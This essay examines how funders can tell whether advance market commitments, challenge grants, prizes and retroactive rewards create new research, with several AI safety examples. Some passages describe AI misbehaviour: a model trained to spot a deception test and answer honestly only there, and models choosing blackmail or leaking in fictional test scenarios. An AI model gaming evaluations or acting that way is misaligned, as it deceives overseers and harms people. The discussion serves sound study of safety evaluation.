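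Frontier calls this an AMC, but unlike the vaccine AMC, it does not fix a price or quantity in advance, and Frontier's staff and advisers choose which companies to buy from. Frontier pays some young companies up front, typically $250,000 to $1.5 million, which is close to a grant. Under its larger contracts, of about $10 million to $50 million, it pays only when the company delivers.

By October 2026, Frontier had contracted for 1.84 million tons of carbon removal for $679 million, or about $370 a ton, according to its *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of that amount. In a letter to buyers, Frontier (2026) acknowledged that many companies had delivered late or fallen short in 2025, but reported that its suppliers had started building enough capacity to remove another 1.4 million tons a year.

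To show that it makes a difference, Frontier counts how often it was a company's first customer. In its 2024 update, it reported being the first customer of 26 of the 33 companies it had paid up front, and signing the first large delivery contract with 9 of 11 others. This is better evidence than the number of tons contracted, since a company with no customers is more likely to need one. But another buyer might have signed six months later, in which case Frontier only made the first sale happen sooner.

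Frontier also notes that the number of carbon removal companies has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds. It can't take credit for all of that growth, since Microsoft, which is not one of its buyers, bought roughly 90% of carbon removal credits in 2025, according to the market review *Reflecting on Progress*. Frontier probably contributed most clearly to the methods for which its buyers signed the first commercial deals, such as adding alkaline material to the ocean. It will spend most of its new money on 10 to 15 larger contracts to bring projects to commercial scale. This moves it towards closer targets, where it should be judged mainly by the extra capacity it causes.

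### Devices that stop a data centre from training models

In July 2026, Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* suggested an advance market commitment (AMC) for devices that stop data centres from training new AI models but still let them run finished ones. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, had argued for modifying data centres in this way. The restriction could help rival governments agree to pause the development of more powerful models without giving up the ones they already use. Delaney proposed that a funder either commit to buying a set number of the devices or offer a prize for a working prototype.

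Technology for checking how data centres are used is somewhere between a close and a distant target. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that such checks could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, but that one scheme would need purpose-built hardware. Design work is already under way. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would record a data centre's work and recheck random samples of it, which could show whether the machines were running or training models.

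The case that a promise to buy would create new work is stronger for devices that limit what a data centre can do than it was for the pneumococcal vaccine. Pfizer and GSK could sell their vaccines at high prices in rich countries, so they had good reason to develop them anyway. Data centre owners have little commercial reason to buy devices that restrict them. Without support from a funder or government, a company would probably never manufacture such devices in quantity, although researchers might still publish designs and build prototypes.

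The lack of other customers is also the proposal's main weakness. A funder could buy 10,000 devices and have nowhere to install them. The vaccine AMC paid only when a country ordered doses. A safety funder could similarly pay only for devices installed in working data centres, with the operator or a government covering part of the cost. But suppliers would then be betting on a political agreement that may never come, and the fund would have to offer enough to justify the risk.

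The specification would be harder to write than one for a vaccine, because the device has to work against people trying to defeat it. Training a large model usually requires machines to exchange far more data than running one does, so a device might limit that traffic. Engineers could respond with training methods that exchange less. The specification would therefore need to include tests in which independent experts attack the device, and probably some way to withhold further payments if a new attack succeeded after the first sales.

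The funder would also have to decide whether it was paying mainly for design or for manufacturing. Governments that distrust each other would want to inspect the design, and once it was public, other companies might copy it and collect the purchase money. A prize for the prototype, followed by an advance market commitment for the devices, would pay the designer for the research and the manufacturer for the factory. The funder could also see whether the design worked before committing most of the money.

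### Which safety work a funder can count

An AMC suits safety work that a buyer can describe in advance, test reliably and want in quantity. Secure data centres are one candidate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design to protect AI models from theft by foreign governments and describes it as buildable with proven technology. That makes it a technologically close target, so an AMC would mainly add construction rather than new research. Independent safety audits might also qualify. A funder could promise to pay for 200 audits to a published standard and could easily check how many were done, but auditors paid per audit would have a reason to do each one as cheaply as the standard allowed.

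Most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, does not have a product that a funder could specify in advance. Delaney doubts that a funder could describe a solution in enough detail, even for a narrow part of the problem. For example, a funder could promise to pay for any method that cut a model's deceptive answers by 90% on a given test. But a team could meet that target, and get paid, by training the model to recognise the test and answer honestly only there.

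Even with a perfect specification, a funder would rarely want a second copy of a piece of alignment research, because a proof or a training method costs almost nothing to copy once published. Vaccines have to be manufactured for each child, so the main thing the pneumococcal AMC could add was money for a larger factory when a vaccine was nearly finished. Alignment research needs no factory, so a promise to buy a nearly finished piece can at most bring forward its publication or improve it a little.

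The cost of adopting a method is an exception. If a safety technique made a model 10% more expensive to run, a funder could supplement the revenue of each developer that adopted it, up to a fixed total. The funder could count the developers and check that they were using the technique. Developers that had already decided to adopt it would claim the money too, so the funder would need to know their plans before announcing the offer.

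## Challenge grants and the relabelling of existing research

A challenge grant pays out much earlier than an advance market commitment, which pays when a product arrives. The funder has only a proposal to judge. The applicant describes a project, explains how it fits the funder's topic, and gets the money if the description persuades the reviewers. The UK's Alignment Project funds alignment research this way.

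Relabelling is easy under these conditions because rewriting a proposal costs much less than changing a research programme. Suppose moving to the funder's topic would cost a laboratory £80,000 in lost time, while describing its current project in the funder's terms would cost £4,000. If reviewers can't tell the difference, the laboratory will keep its project and change the description. Myers's estimates of what it takes to move a scientist to a new topic suggest that many applicants face a similar choice.

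Reviewers may even prefer a proposal that relabels existing work. They want evidence that a project will succeed, and a team that has half finished it can show results. *Science eats its seed corn*, a blog post about research funding, says that scientists almost need to have done a project before applying for money to do it. That is only one observer's impression, but it matches the advantage existing work had in the earlier model of prizes.

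Scientists can adjust their wording quickly when a funder's preferences change. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined economics papers before and after a US government ban on certain words. The share of papers using the targeted terms in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.7 percentage points more at universities that relied heavily on federal money than at others. Some economists may have abandoned the research and others may only have reworded it, but the share would fall in either case.

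### From a new introduction to double billing

In the mildest form of relabelling, researchers write a new introduction but don't change their experiments. For example, a university group might already study how often language models are confident but wrong. When a funder calls for research on deceptive AI, the group could add two paragraphs arguing that overconfident answers mislead users.

The group could also split off part of its current work and present it as a new project. For example, it might already have a grant to measure overconfidence and to reduce it. It could give the work on reducing overconfidence a new title, its own staff and a separate timetable, and ask the new funder for £300,000. If the funder agrees, the older grant has £300,000 to spare, so the new funder has in effect paid for whatever the group does with that money. That could be more safety research or something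 the safety funder would never have chosen.

Alternatively, the group could propose experiments it has already finished, publish them under the new grant and spend the money on its next project. The funder would get the results it was promised and would probably consider the grant unusually successful.

The most extreme case is double billing, in which a group charges two funders for the same hours or equipment. This normally breaks the terms of both grants, whereas giving existing work a new introduction breaks no rule. It is not double billing if both funders knowingly share a cost.

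A grant for an old project can still produce additional research if the project would otherwise have run out of money and stopped. The funder therefore needs to know what the group's budget would have been without the grant, which is harder to find out than when the project began.

Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorts these responses into changing the funding environment, acquiring money, finding ways to use it, and adapting the content of the research. Most relabelling is a way of acquiring or using money. New work requires a change in content, but a researcher can promise one in a proposal without making it. Laudel adds that all these responses have some effect on the research, so even a group that only wanted the money may run an extra experiment to satisfy the funder.

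*The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) cites evidence that researchers who compete for funding tend to adapt their agendas to the programmes on offer and avoid risky projects. A call for proposals can therefore produce real but cautious changes in research, alongside relabelling.

How much freedom a grant allows after the award also matters. In the interviews with 21 biomedical researchers described earlier, many of those who had changed direction mid-project said that their funding gave them protected space to do so. One compared some funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. The Research on Research Institute concludes that funders should consider offering more flexible grants. That is good advice for encouraging discoveries, but flexible grants also let a group that never meant to change topic carry on with its existing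 work.

### Chinese companies and a tax threshold

Relabelling is hard to measure in a grant programme because nobody records what the research would have been called without the grant. Company accounts provide better evidence. The best measurement comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which studied a tax break for companies that spend a large enough share of their sales on research and development (R&D).

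From 2008, companies that qualified for the InnoCom scheme paid 15% tax on their profits instead of 25%. To qualify, large companies had to spend at least 3% of sales on R&D, medium ones 4% and small ones 6%. A large company that raised its R&D spending from 2.9% to 3% of sales went from getting nothing to being able to apply for the whole tax cut.

Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies' reported R&D clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for other sizes, so the tax break was almost certainly the reason. The researchers used the distribution of reported R&D away from the thresholds to estimate how many companies would have reported each level without the tax break. They concluded that in 2011 the tax break raised reported R&D by 25% among the large companies in the affected range, 17%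 among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

The study used a feature of Chinese accounting to find out how much of the increase in reported R&D was real. Companies report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, which also include office salaries, travel and equipment. If a company hires more scientists, it reports more R&D, and its other administrative expenses need not change. But if it reclassifies an office manager as a researcher, reported R&D goes up and other administrative expenses go down by the same amount.

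Consider an invented company with sales of 1 billion yuan.

| Million yuan | Without the scheme | All new research | Partly relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real R&D | 20 | 30 | 23 |
| Office costs reported as R&D | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Reported R&D | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Other administrative expenses reported | 60 | 60 | 53 |

The company reaches the 3% threshold either way, and only the last row shows the relabelling. Chen and colleagues found this kind of drop in the real data. At the threshold, other administrative expenses fell by 0.8% of sales among large companies, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to report, and by 1.3% among medium companies and 1.4% among small ones. They found no sign that companies were also misreporting their sales or shifting other kinds of cost.

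The drop alone does not show what share of R&D was relabelled, because companies that chose to qualify may have differed from the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company can do more research, relabel other costs or ignore the scheme. Relabelling costs a company more as it makes up a larger share of reported R&D, because the company is more likely to be caught. They then estimated the costs and benefits that best reproduce the clustering, the drop in other expenses and the differences in productivity among large companies, which do most of the research.

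By this estimate, 24.2% of the R&D reported by companies that responded to the scheme was relabelled. The share ranged from about 4% for companies near the bottom of the distribution to 42% for those near the top. Companies with the fewest good research opportunities relabelled most. Real research also increased, by 16.4% at the median company.

A funder would care more about the share of the *increase* that was relabelled. If the median company relabelled the average share, relabelling accounted for roughly 70% of the increase it reported, much as in the invented example. But an earlier draft of the study (2018, revised in 2019) put relabelling at 30% of the increase, so the 70% is much less certain than the 24.2%.

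Part of the drop in office costs might also have been genuine, for example if companies cut administration to pay for research, or had previously failed to count some real R&D. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, and their other results hardly changed.

The 24.2% figure can't be applied to research grants, because the rewards for relabelling and the risk of getting caught are different. Two of the study's other results are more useful to a funder. In simulations, a larger tax cut produced more real research but also a larger relabelled share. With a threshold of 6%, lowering the favourable tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. A bigger grant could similarly attract both more new work and more relabelling. The simulations also suggested that when relabelling is easy, a threshold can work better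 than a tax credit open to every company, because inspectors have fewer companies to check. A funder with only ten winners could likewise examine each one's budget.

### Swedish applicants who won and lost

Research topics have no equivalent of the tax accounts, but economists can compare what scientists publish before and after a funding call. Mancuso and Broström (2026) did this in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* for calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Each call asked for a specific type of research that the foundation wanted to strengthen.

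They measured how similar each scientist's research topics were to the topic of a call, and how much that similarity changed afterwards, for winners, rejected applicants and comparable scientists in the same fields who had not applied. Comparing these groups can separate two effects of a call. The *announcement effect* is the change in what people work on because the call exists, whether or not they win. The *funding effect* is the further change among those who receive the money.

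*announcement effect on applicants = shift among losers − shift among non-applicants*

*funding effect = shift among winners − shift among losers*

Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did. But winners and losers moved at a similar rate, and Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference between them. Differences in how much the groups published afterwards did not explain the results.

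Taken at face value, the formulas give a clear announcement effect and little or no funding effect. Preparing a proposal may have led scientists to read new literature, find collaborators and develop an idea they wanted to pursue even without the grant. If so, the foundation influenced every applicant, including those it did not fund. It might have achieved the same shift with fewer awards, though with too few, scientists would stop applying.

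Alternatively, the scientists who applied may already have been moving towards the topic. In that case, the call changed nobody's direction, and the shift among applicants reflects only who thought it worth applying. Both effects would then be close to zero, and much of the money probably went to work that was already planned. Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the effect of the call from this kind of selection.

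The result for winners and losers is a little easier to interpret because both groups chose to apply. But reviewers may have picked the scientists whose work was already closest to the call and who therefore had less room to move towards it, which would hide some of the funding effect. The measure also captures the direction of research, not its amount. If a loser wrote two papers on the topic and a winner wrote eight, the measure could show the same shift for both as long as each had the same mix of topics, even though the grant would have paid for six more papers.

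Rejected applicants may also have found the money elsewhere. If so, winners could perhaps have done the same, and the grant mainly saved them from having to look for other funding. A safety funder could learn a lot by asking rejected applicants a year later whether they had done the project anyway.

### Papers that credit the grant and papers that don't

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) has since compared targeted grants with open ones, for which scientists propose their own topics. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (2026) covers programmes run by the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation.

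Brady, Traag and colleagues described the method in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, presented at a conference in 2025. They had gathered data on more than 10,000 targeted grants and more than 80,000 open ones from these two funders and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. They grouped publications into topics by which papers cited each other, then compared how likely each grant's lead researcher was to publish on a topic before and after the award. They used open grants as the baseline because researchers change topics over time even when funders don't encourage it.

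Papers that credited a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus. But when RoRI looked at everything the same researchers published before, during and after the grant, it found that their focus shifted gradually, and about as much as that of researchers with open funding.

As an example of relabelling, imagine a researcher who publishes ten papers a year, two of them on ageing. They win a grant for ageing research and credit it in those two papers. All the papers that credit the grant are about ageing, but ageing still makes up only a fifth of the researcher's output. A funder who read only the credited papers would think the grant had worked.

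Other explanations fit just as well. RoRI compared how *far* researchers' topics shifted under each kind of funding. A targeted grant might have moved its winner towards the funder's topic, while someone with an open grant moved just as far in a direction of their own choosing. The targeted grant would then have determined the direction of the research, even though the shifts were equally large. Or the grant may have let a specialist on ageing hire two more people and do more of everything, which would leave the mix of topics unchanged.

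A single grant may also be too small to have a noticeable effect on a researcher's total output. According to *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), Swiss universities get on average more than 70% of their funding from institutional budgets, so researchers there can continue working without project grants. A grant that added one new paper in twenty would barely change their average output.

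Chen and colleagues' accounting method suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. If a researcher's papers on ageing that credit the grant go up by two a year while their other papers on ageing go down by two, the grant has probably paid for existing work. If the total goes up, and the researcher was not already planning to expand, some of the work is probably new.

RoRI cautions that its findings do not mean that targeted funding is ineffective. It looked only at publications, and programmes that funders call "targeted" vary widely in their aims and design. Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields...* reported that targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term, but RoRI claimed only to have found no clear evidence of larger shifts.

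In a larger British comparison, *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) matched 10,475 recipients of thematic and open grants in physics, engineering and bioscience. They did find that those with thematic grants changed their research interests more, but both groups tended to return to what they had studied before when the money ran out.

Relabelling alone would not produce this pattern, because researchers who changed only their introductions would have no new topic to drift back from. Madsen and Nielsen also identified topics from citations instead of the wording of abstracts, which makes cosmetic changes easier to detect, although authors can add fashionable references too. The British grants therefore probably paid for some new work, at least for a few years. Myers found a more lasting change among winners of the American calls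 described earlier, perhaps because many of those calls were meant to fill gaps. Based on the four studies, funders can reasonably expect a targeted grant to pay for a project in the chosen field, but they can't count on the researcher staying in that field permanently.

Funders may do better not to try to move researchers into new topics at all. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) says that moving away from familiar areas could make research less influential. It supports the sociologist Jochen Gläser's conclusion that the most effective way to promote a topic is to give resources to people who already work on it. This is sensible if those people are short of money, since they can then do more of what they are good at. But they can also relabel existing work more easily than other applicants, so a funder who follows this advice has to check that they would do more with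 the grant than without it.

### What development challenge funds ask

Challenge funds in international development share the cost of projects that companies run in poorer countries, such as a new way to sell seeds to small farmers. To try to avoid subsidising what a company would have done anyway for profit, they typically ask applicants why they cannot pay for the project themselves or borrow the money, what they would do if the fund turned them down, and how much of their own money they will put in.

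A grant changes the decision of a company that cares only about profit if the project would lose money without the grant and make money with it. Suppose a fund offers £100,000. One company expects its project to lose £50,000 without help, so it goes ahead only because the grant turns that loss into a £50,000 profit. Another expects to make £200,000 without the grant, so it would do the same project without it. But funds also want projects that will survive after the grant ends, and the second company's application is much stronger on that criterion.

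Requiring companies to contribute their own money has the same problem. A company that risks £100,000 probably believes in its project and will run it carefully, but it is also more likely to be able to pay the other £100,000 itself.

An applicant who wants the money will say that the project depends on it. The candid answers from participants in Ideas to Impact mostly came after the awards, so a fund that asks beforehand should expect less candour. It should give more weight to evidence that the applicant did not write for the application, such as a bank's refusal or a budget that the company approved before the fund announced the call.

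A safety funder could ask a research group for similar documents. A list of current grants and the end dates of staff contracts would help show whether the group already had money for the project. If a postdoctoral researcher has a contract until 2029 to build the proposed tool, the group will probably build it anyway. The group has a better case that the grant would create new work if that researcher is about to leave for a job outside the field.

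### When a gain in capability is called a gain in safety

Safety funders face another kind of relabelling, where the work is new but not really about safety. A company may use the term "safety research" for work that improves its models at everything, because more capable models also make fewer mistakes. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how easily this could happen.

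*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a research team's summary of its own work, describes tests of dozens of open language models on standard benchmarks. The team combined the results into a general capability score for each model, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks followed it. The team reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability.

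A benchmark's label was a poor guide to which half it fell into. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness, closely tracked general capability. Fixed tests of resistance to misleading inputs did too, but tests in which the attack adapts to the model did not. Some properties got worse as models became more capable, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The correlation matters for additionality because developers are already spending huge sums on making models more capable. If a truthfulness score rises with every new generation, a prize for raising it may only bring the improvement forward by a few months. A funder could estimate how much of an entry's gain goes beyond this:

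*extra safety gain = rise in safety score − (usual rise in safety score per point of capability × rise in capability score)*

Suppose a winning method raises a model's truthfulness score by 10 points and its capability score by 8. If other models typically gain one point of truthfulness for each point of capability, only 2 of the 10 points go beyond what the capability gain would predict. If the method had left capability unchanged, all 10 would. This calculation requires knowing how steeply the safety score rises with capability, which the correlation alone doesn't show. A commenter on the team's summary pointed out that this slope matters because, when it is shallow, a capability gain produces only a tiny safety improvement, which nobody can advertise as a breakthrough.

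There are good reasons not to use the correlation as a strict test of what counts as safety work. A more truthful model may be safer however it became truthful. The correlation can also change, and Ren and colleagues note that truthfulness seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models. Newer models have often had more safety training and more general training, so some of the correlation may reflect safety work that succeeded. Ren and colleagues argue that problems that shrink as models improve need less help from safety researchers than problems that remain, but they do not claim that safety and capability are always separate. Their argument seems right for a funder who wants additional work, unless the improvement would otherwise arrive too late to prevent harm.

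Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. Safety benchmarks described as measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. An applicant who wants to show progress on, say, bias can therefore choose whichever benchmark makes the work look best.

Companies often report accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, as their only measure of bias when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on this score were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, although Ren and colleagues had found that bias benchmarks generally correlated weakly with capability. A prize for improving BBQ accuracy might mostly reward better reasoning.

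Even a single benchmark can correlate strongly or weakly with general knowledge, depending on how it is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Across 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

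F1 also has a serious loophole. Just over half the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. That score beat five of the 21 real models in the comparison, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A funder who paid for the highest F1 score could end up paying for a program that does no safety reasoning.

Some safety tests do seem to detect something beyond general knowledge. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and a separate test of whether users can trick a model into giving harmful answers, though the estimate is imprecise. More knowledgeable models were also somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Scaling up models is unlikely to fix this problem by itself, so work on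 it is more likely to be additional.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings, many of them unrelated to capability. They recommend that designers state what a benchmark cannot measure and draw more on established risk management methods. A low correlation with capability is therefore not enough to make a benchmark a good target for a prize, since random numbers would also have a low correlation.

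A funder who wants to use these correlations also needs to calculate them from many models. Across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, the share of safe records correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge, but this fell to 0.16 once they had tested 20. A funder who relied on the first nine would have wrongly dismissed the score as a measure of general knowledge.

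## Whether rewarding finished work changes what is done next

A funder that distrusts benchmarks could name no target, wait a year, and reward whichever work proved most useful. This would be a recognition prize, which usually comes too late to add anything to the winning work.

Rewarding finished work could still affect later work. If researchers expect another round, some may start projects now in the hope of winning it. Others may take up the winning topic, whether or not they want a prize themselves. The winners may use the time, standing and money that the prize brings to do more work, or different work.

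### What happens to a topic after a prize

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) is the largest study of whether people take up prizewinning topics. It covers 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The researchers linked each award to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, giving 11,539 prizewinning topics.

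They matched each of these with five topics in the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years. The match covered six measures, including papers, citations, newcomers and the number of "stars", the 5% most cited scientists in the discipline. They then tracked how far the topics drew apart:

*growth gap = (prizewinning topic − average of matched topics) ÷ average of matched topics*

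The gap between the prizewinning topics and the matched ones opened in the year after the prize and kept widening. Ten years later, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers, 33% more citations, 37% more newcomers and 47% more star scientists.

Some of this growth probably displaced work on other topics. About 46% of the newcomers were publishing for the first time, so more than half had already published on something else.

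A harder problem is that committees may choose topics that are about to grow anyway. Jin and colleagues report statistical links and do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. Their matching removes differences in past growth, but committee members know more than the publication counts. They may have heard, for example, that a new technique has just made a topic much easier to study. They would not need much foresight, since a topic that grows 3.4% faster each year will be 40% larger than a comparable topic after ten years.

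The timing of the gap doesn't show whether the prize caused it. The researchers chose topics that had grown alike up to the prize year, so any difference in the topics' prospects would also appear only afterwards.

Extra research funding probably does not explain the growth. The researchers could check NIH grants for 2,853 of the topics, and funding for the prizewinning ones stayed about the same after the award. Growth was larger when the prize honoured recent research. That might be a reason for a safety funder to reward new topics instead of lifetime achievement, but committees may also find it easier to spot a recent topic that is about to grow. Citations grew only slightly more after cash prizes than after prizes without money, much as medals mattered more than cash at the Victorian agricultural shows.

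A funder also shouldn't expect one prize to have the average effect. Only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics.

### What happens to the winners

A topic can grow even if the winner leaves it. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) studied the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. It goes to two to four people under 40 every four years. Its founder, John Charles Fields, hoped it would encourage the winners to achieve more.

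The researchers compared 47 medallists with 43 "contenders", who had won other major mathematics prizes and whose early work was highly cited. Who got the medal depended a lot on chance. According to a *New York Times* obituary, the probability theorist Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won if he had been born three weeks and a day later.

The medallists and the contenders both published three or four papers a year while they were eligible. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. Their papers also drew fewer citations on average, and they were less likely to write one of the most cited papers in mathematics.

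Much of the fall came from trying new subjects. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in fields far from the author's usual ones. The share later rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists. Allowing for other differences, Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal made a paper about 15 percentage points more likely to be in an unfamiliar field. At four papers a year, that is 0.6 more such papers a year, and each took about 0.2 years longer to prepare. The medallists therefore lost about 0.12 years of work each year, which accounts for half of the 24% fall. Some of the rest may be leisure.

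Fewer papers need not mean less valuable work. The Fields medallist Stephen Smale moved from topology to simple oscillators and built the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. But a safety funder would have mixed feelings about a prize that freed its best researchers to study other subjects.

Winners of other prizes may respond differently. Mathematicians need little equipment, so a medal does not relieve a shortage of money that limits their work, but it might help a safety researcher pay for computing power. A study of the John Bates Clark Medal in economics found that winners became more productive. Borjas and Doran suspect that the medal's committee can see which economists have promising work under way, which could explain the finding.

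After allowing for age, the contenders' output barely changed once they were too old to receive a Fields Medal. If the prospect of the medal had been driving them, their output should have fallen. This suggests that people who are already among the best in a field don't need the hope of a particular prize to keep working, although the contenders may have been working towards other prizes by then, or may have kept the habits they formed while competing.

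### The case for paying established researchers first

The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded finished work on AI safety, ended it in early 2019 after four rounds. In the online discussion that followed, some people complained that it had paid researchers who would have done the work anyway. One participant replied that such payments were a waste of money in themselves but could still be worth making. The argument runs roughly as follows:

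1. A few people produce most of the best research, and a newcomer may need many months to match them.
2. The first rounds will therefore mostly reward people who are already doing the work.
3. Capable newcomers will make the effort only if they expect to be paid once they succeed.
4. Seeing the funder pay for good work round after round leads them to expect this.
5. The funder is still paying when their work is ready.

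If all five are true, the early payments are needed to make later rewards believable, and a funder who judges the prize after six months will give up too soon. The participant also thought funders should commit from the start to running a prize for a substantial time.

The first two premises are plausible, and the penalty researchers face for moving to a new topic supports them. The third probably holds for outsiders choosing what to work on, but the evidence on Fields contenders suggests it is less true of established researchers.

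The fourth is weaker. Newcomers who watch the early rounds learn that the funder pays and who wins. If every winner is an established researcher, they may conclude that the prize will continue but that they have little chance of winning it.

The fifth premise is less likely to hold the longer the work takes. Even if each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, there is only a 42% chance that the prize will still be running for a project that will be ready in three rounds' time.

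### A prize with two rounds

The funder's credibility matters. Suppose a funder awards three $200,000 prizes for finished safety research and says it hopes to do the same next year. The first $600,000 goes to work that already exists.

Ten teams are each considering a new project for the second round. The cheapest would cost $10,000, the next $15,000, and so on up to $55,000. Winning is worth another $60,000 in reputation, and each team thinks it would have a 20% chance if the round took place. It starts work if

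*chance that the funder continues × 20% × $260,000 > cost of the project*

The teams have to decide before they know whether there will be a second round. Suppose that every team that starts also finishes.

| Teams' estimate of the chance of a second round | New projects | Cost per new project if the funder continues | Cost per new project if the funder stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | $133,000 | $67,000 |
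| 75% | 6 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | 4 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| 25% | 1 | $1,200,000 | $600,000 |

A funder that always meant to run the second round but convinced nobody pays nine times as much per new project as one that everybody trusted. Teams have reason to doubt the funder because, as the last column shows, it can halve its costs by cancelling the second round once they have started. Vaccine companies face the same risk when they build a factory before agreeing on a price.

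Suppose the teams would have put the chance of a second round at 50% without the first round, and that seeing the funder pay raises their estimate to 75%. The first $600,000 has then led to two more projects, at $300,000 each. But if the winners were all established researchers, the teams might also lower their estimate of their own chance of winning from 20% to 10%. Only two teams would then start work, compared with four if the funder had skipped the first round.

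A binding promise would be cheaper. The funder could skip the first round and put $600,000 into an account that it could spend only on next year's prizes. If this fully convinced the teams, nine of them would start work, at a cost of $67,000 per project. Early payments to people who would have worked anyway are therefore worth considering mainly when a funder can't bind itself, or when researchers need examples to learn what the judges value. A few small awards might be enough to provide those examples.

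### Investors who pay for the work first

*Retroactive funding* is the practice of regularly paying for work that has proved useful, so that people will start such work expecting to be paid. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding* compares this to borrowing against a future reward. But even a team that trusts the funder needs money before the prize is paid. An *impact certificate* lets the team raise that money from an investor, who receives a share of whatever a funder later pays for the results.

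Suppose a project costs $40,000 and has a 30% chance of earning $200,000. If the funder is certain to still be paying for finished work when the project ends, an investor can expect $60,000 and will pay for the work. If the chance of that is only 50%, the investor can expect $30,000 and will refuse. So a certificate can solve a team's shortage of money only if an investor trusts that the funder will still be paying.

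Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets tested rewarding finished work on a small scale in 2023, promising at least $20,000 for successful projects related to forecasting. Alexander (2023) reports in *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued the results at $21,125, and only one project had made its investors a profit. Alexander and Manifold's Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

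The most profitable project was a university course on rationality and effective altruism. An investor had bought all of it for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. In one rough estimate of its value, Alexander assumed that half of the students who became committed to these ideas would have found them anyway. This is a sensible correction for what the students would have done without the course, but a funder interested in additionality would also want to know whether the teacher would have run it without the $300.

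The founder of the Base Rate Times, a website that presents prediction markets in the style of a newspaper, received no investment because he asked for more than investors would pay. He built it anyway with his own money. The judges thought it was worth $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the trial. One case proves little, but following up rejected projects would be as useful here as it is with grants.

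Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. A larger round in 2024 had five potential buyers, according to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*, so investors depended less on a single funder. But *What happened to impact markets?* (Chen, 2026), a look back at Chen's funding platform Manifund, concludes that the plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out", because at that scale it wasn't worth the complication. Chen still thinks impact markets could work well for large sums, and suggests that projects could form companies and sell shares. One reader objected that most of the work such markets fund would have happened anyway, and that people have little incentive to start new work unless they are sure of being paid. Selling shares in a company does not answer either objection.

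### Optimism's retroactive rewards

Optimism, a group that runs a network for cryptocurrency transactions, has tested retroactive funding with far more money, paying developers whose software had already benefited the network. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for the first four rounds at more than $100 million.

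Cervone, in *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, compared 315 software projects that took part in the third round of Retro Funding with 852 that had never received it. Over a year that began before the round and ended after it, the number of active developers grew by 13.9% in the first group and shrank by 0.4% in the second. But it grew by 18% among 176 projects that were applying for the first time and had not yet been funded. A simpler explanation than the reward is that growing projects are more likely to apply, though some may have expanded in the hope of being funded. Cervone warns against treating the difference as an effect of the money.

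The fourth round had a clearer effect. More than 50 projects published their code in order to apply, as the rules required. Many projects in the round had been running their software for months or years before publishing any code. The rule therefore did little to create new software, but it let other people inspect and reuse what already existed. A safety funder could get a similar benefit by requiring entrants to release their data and code.

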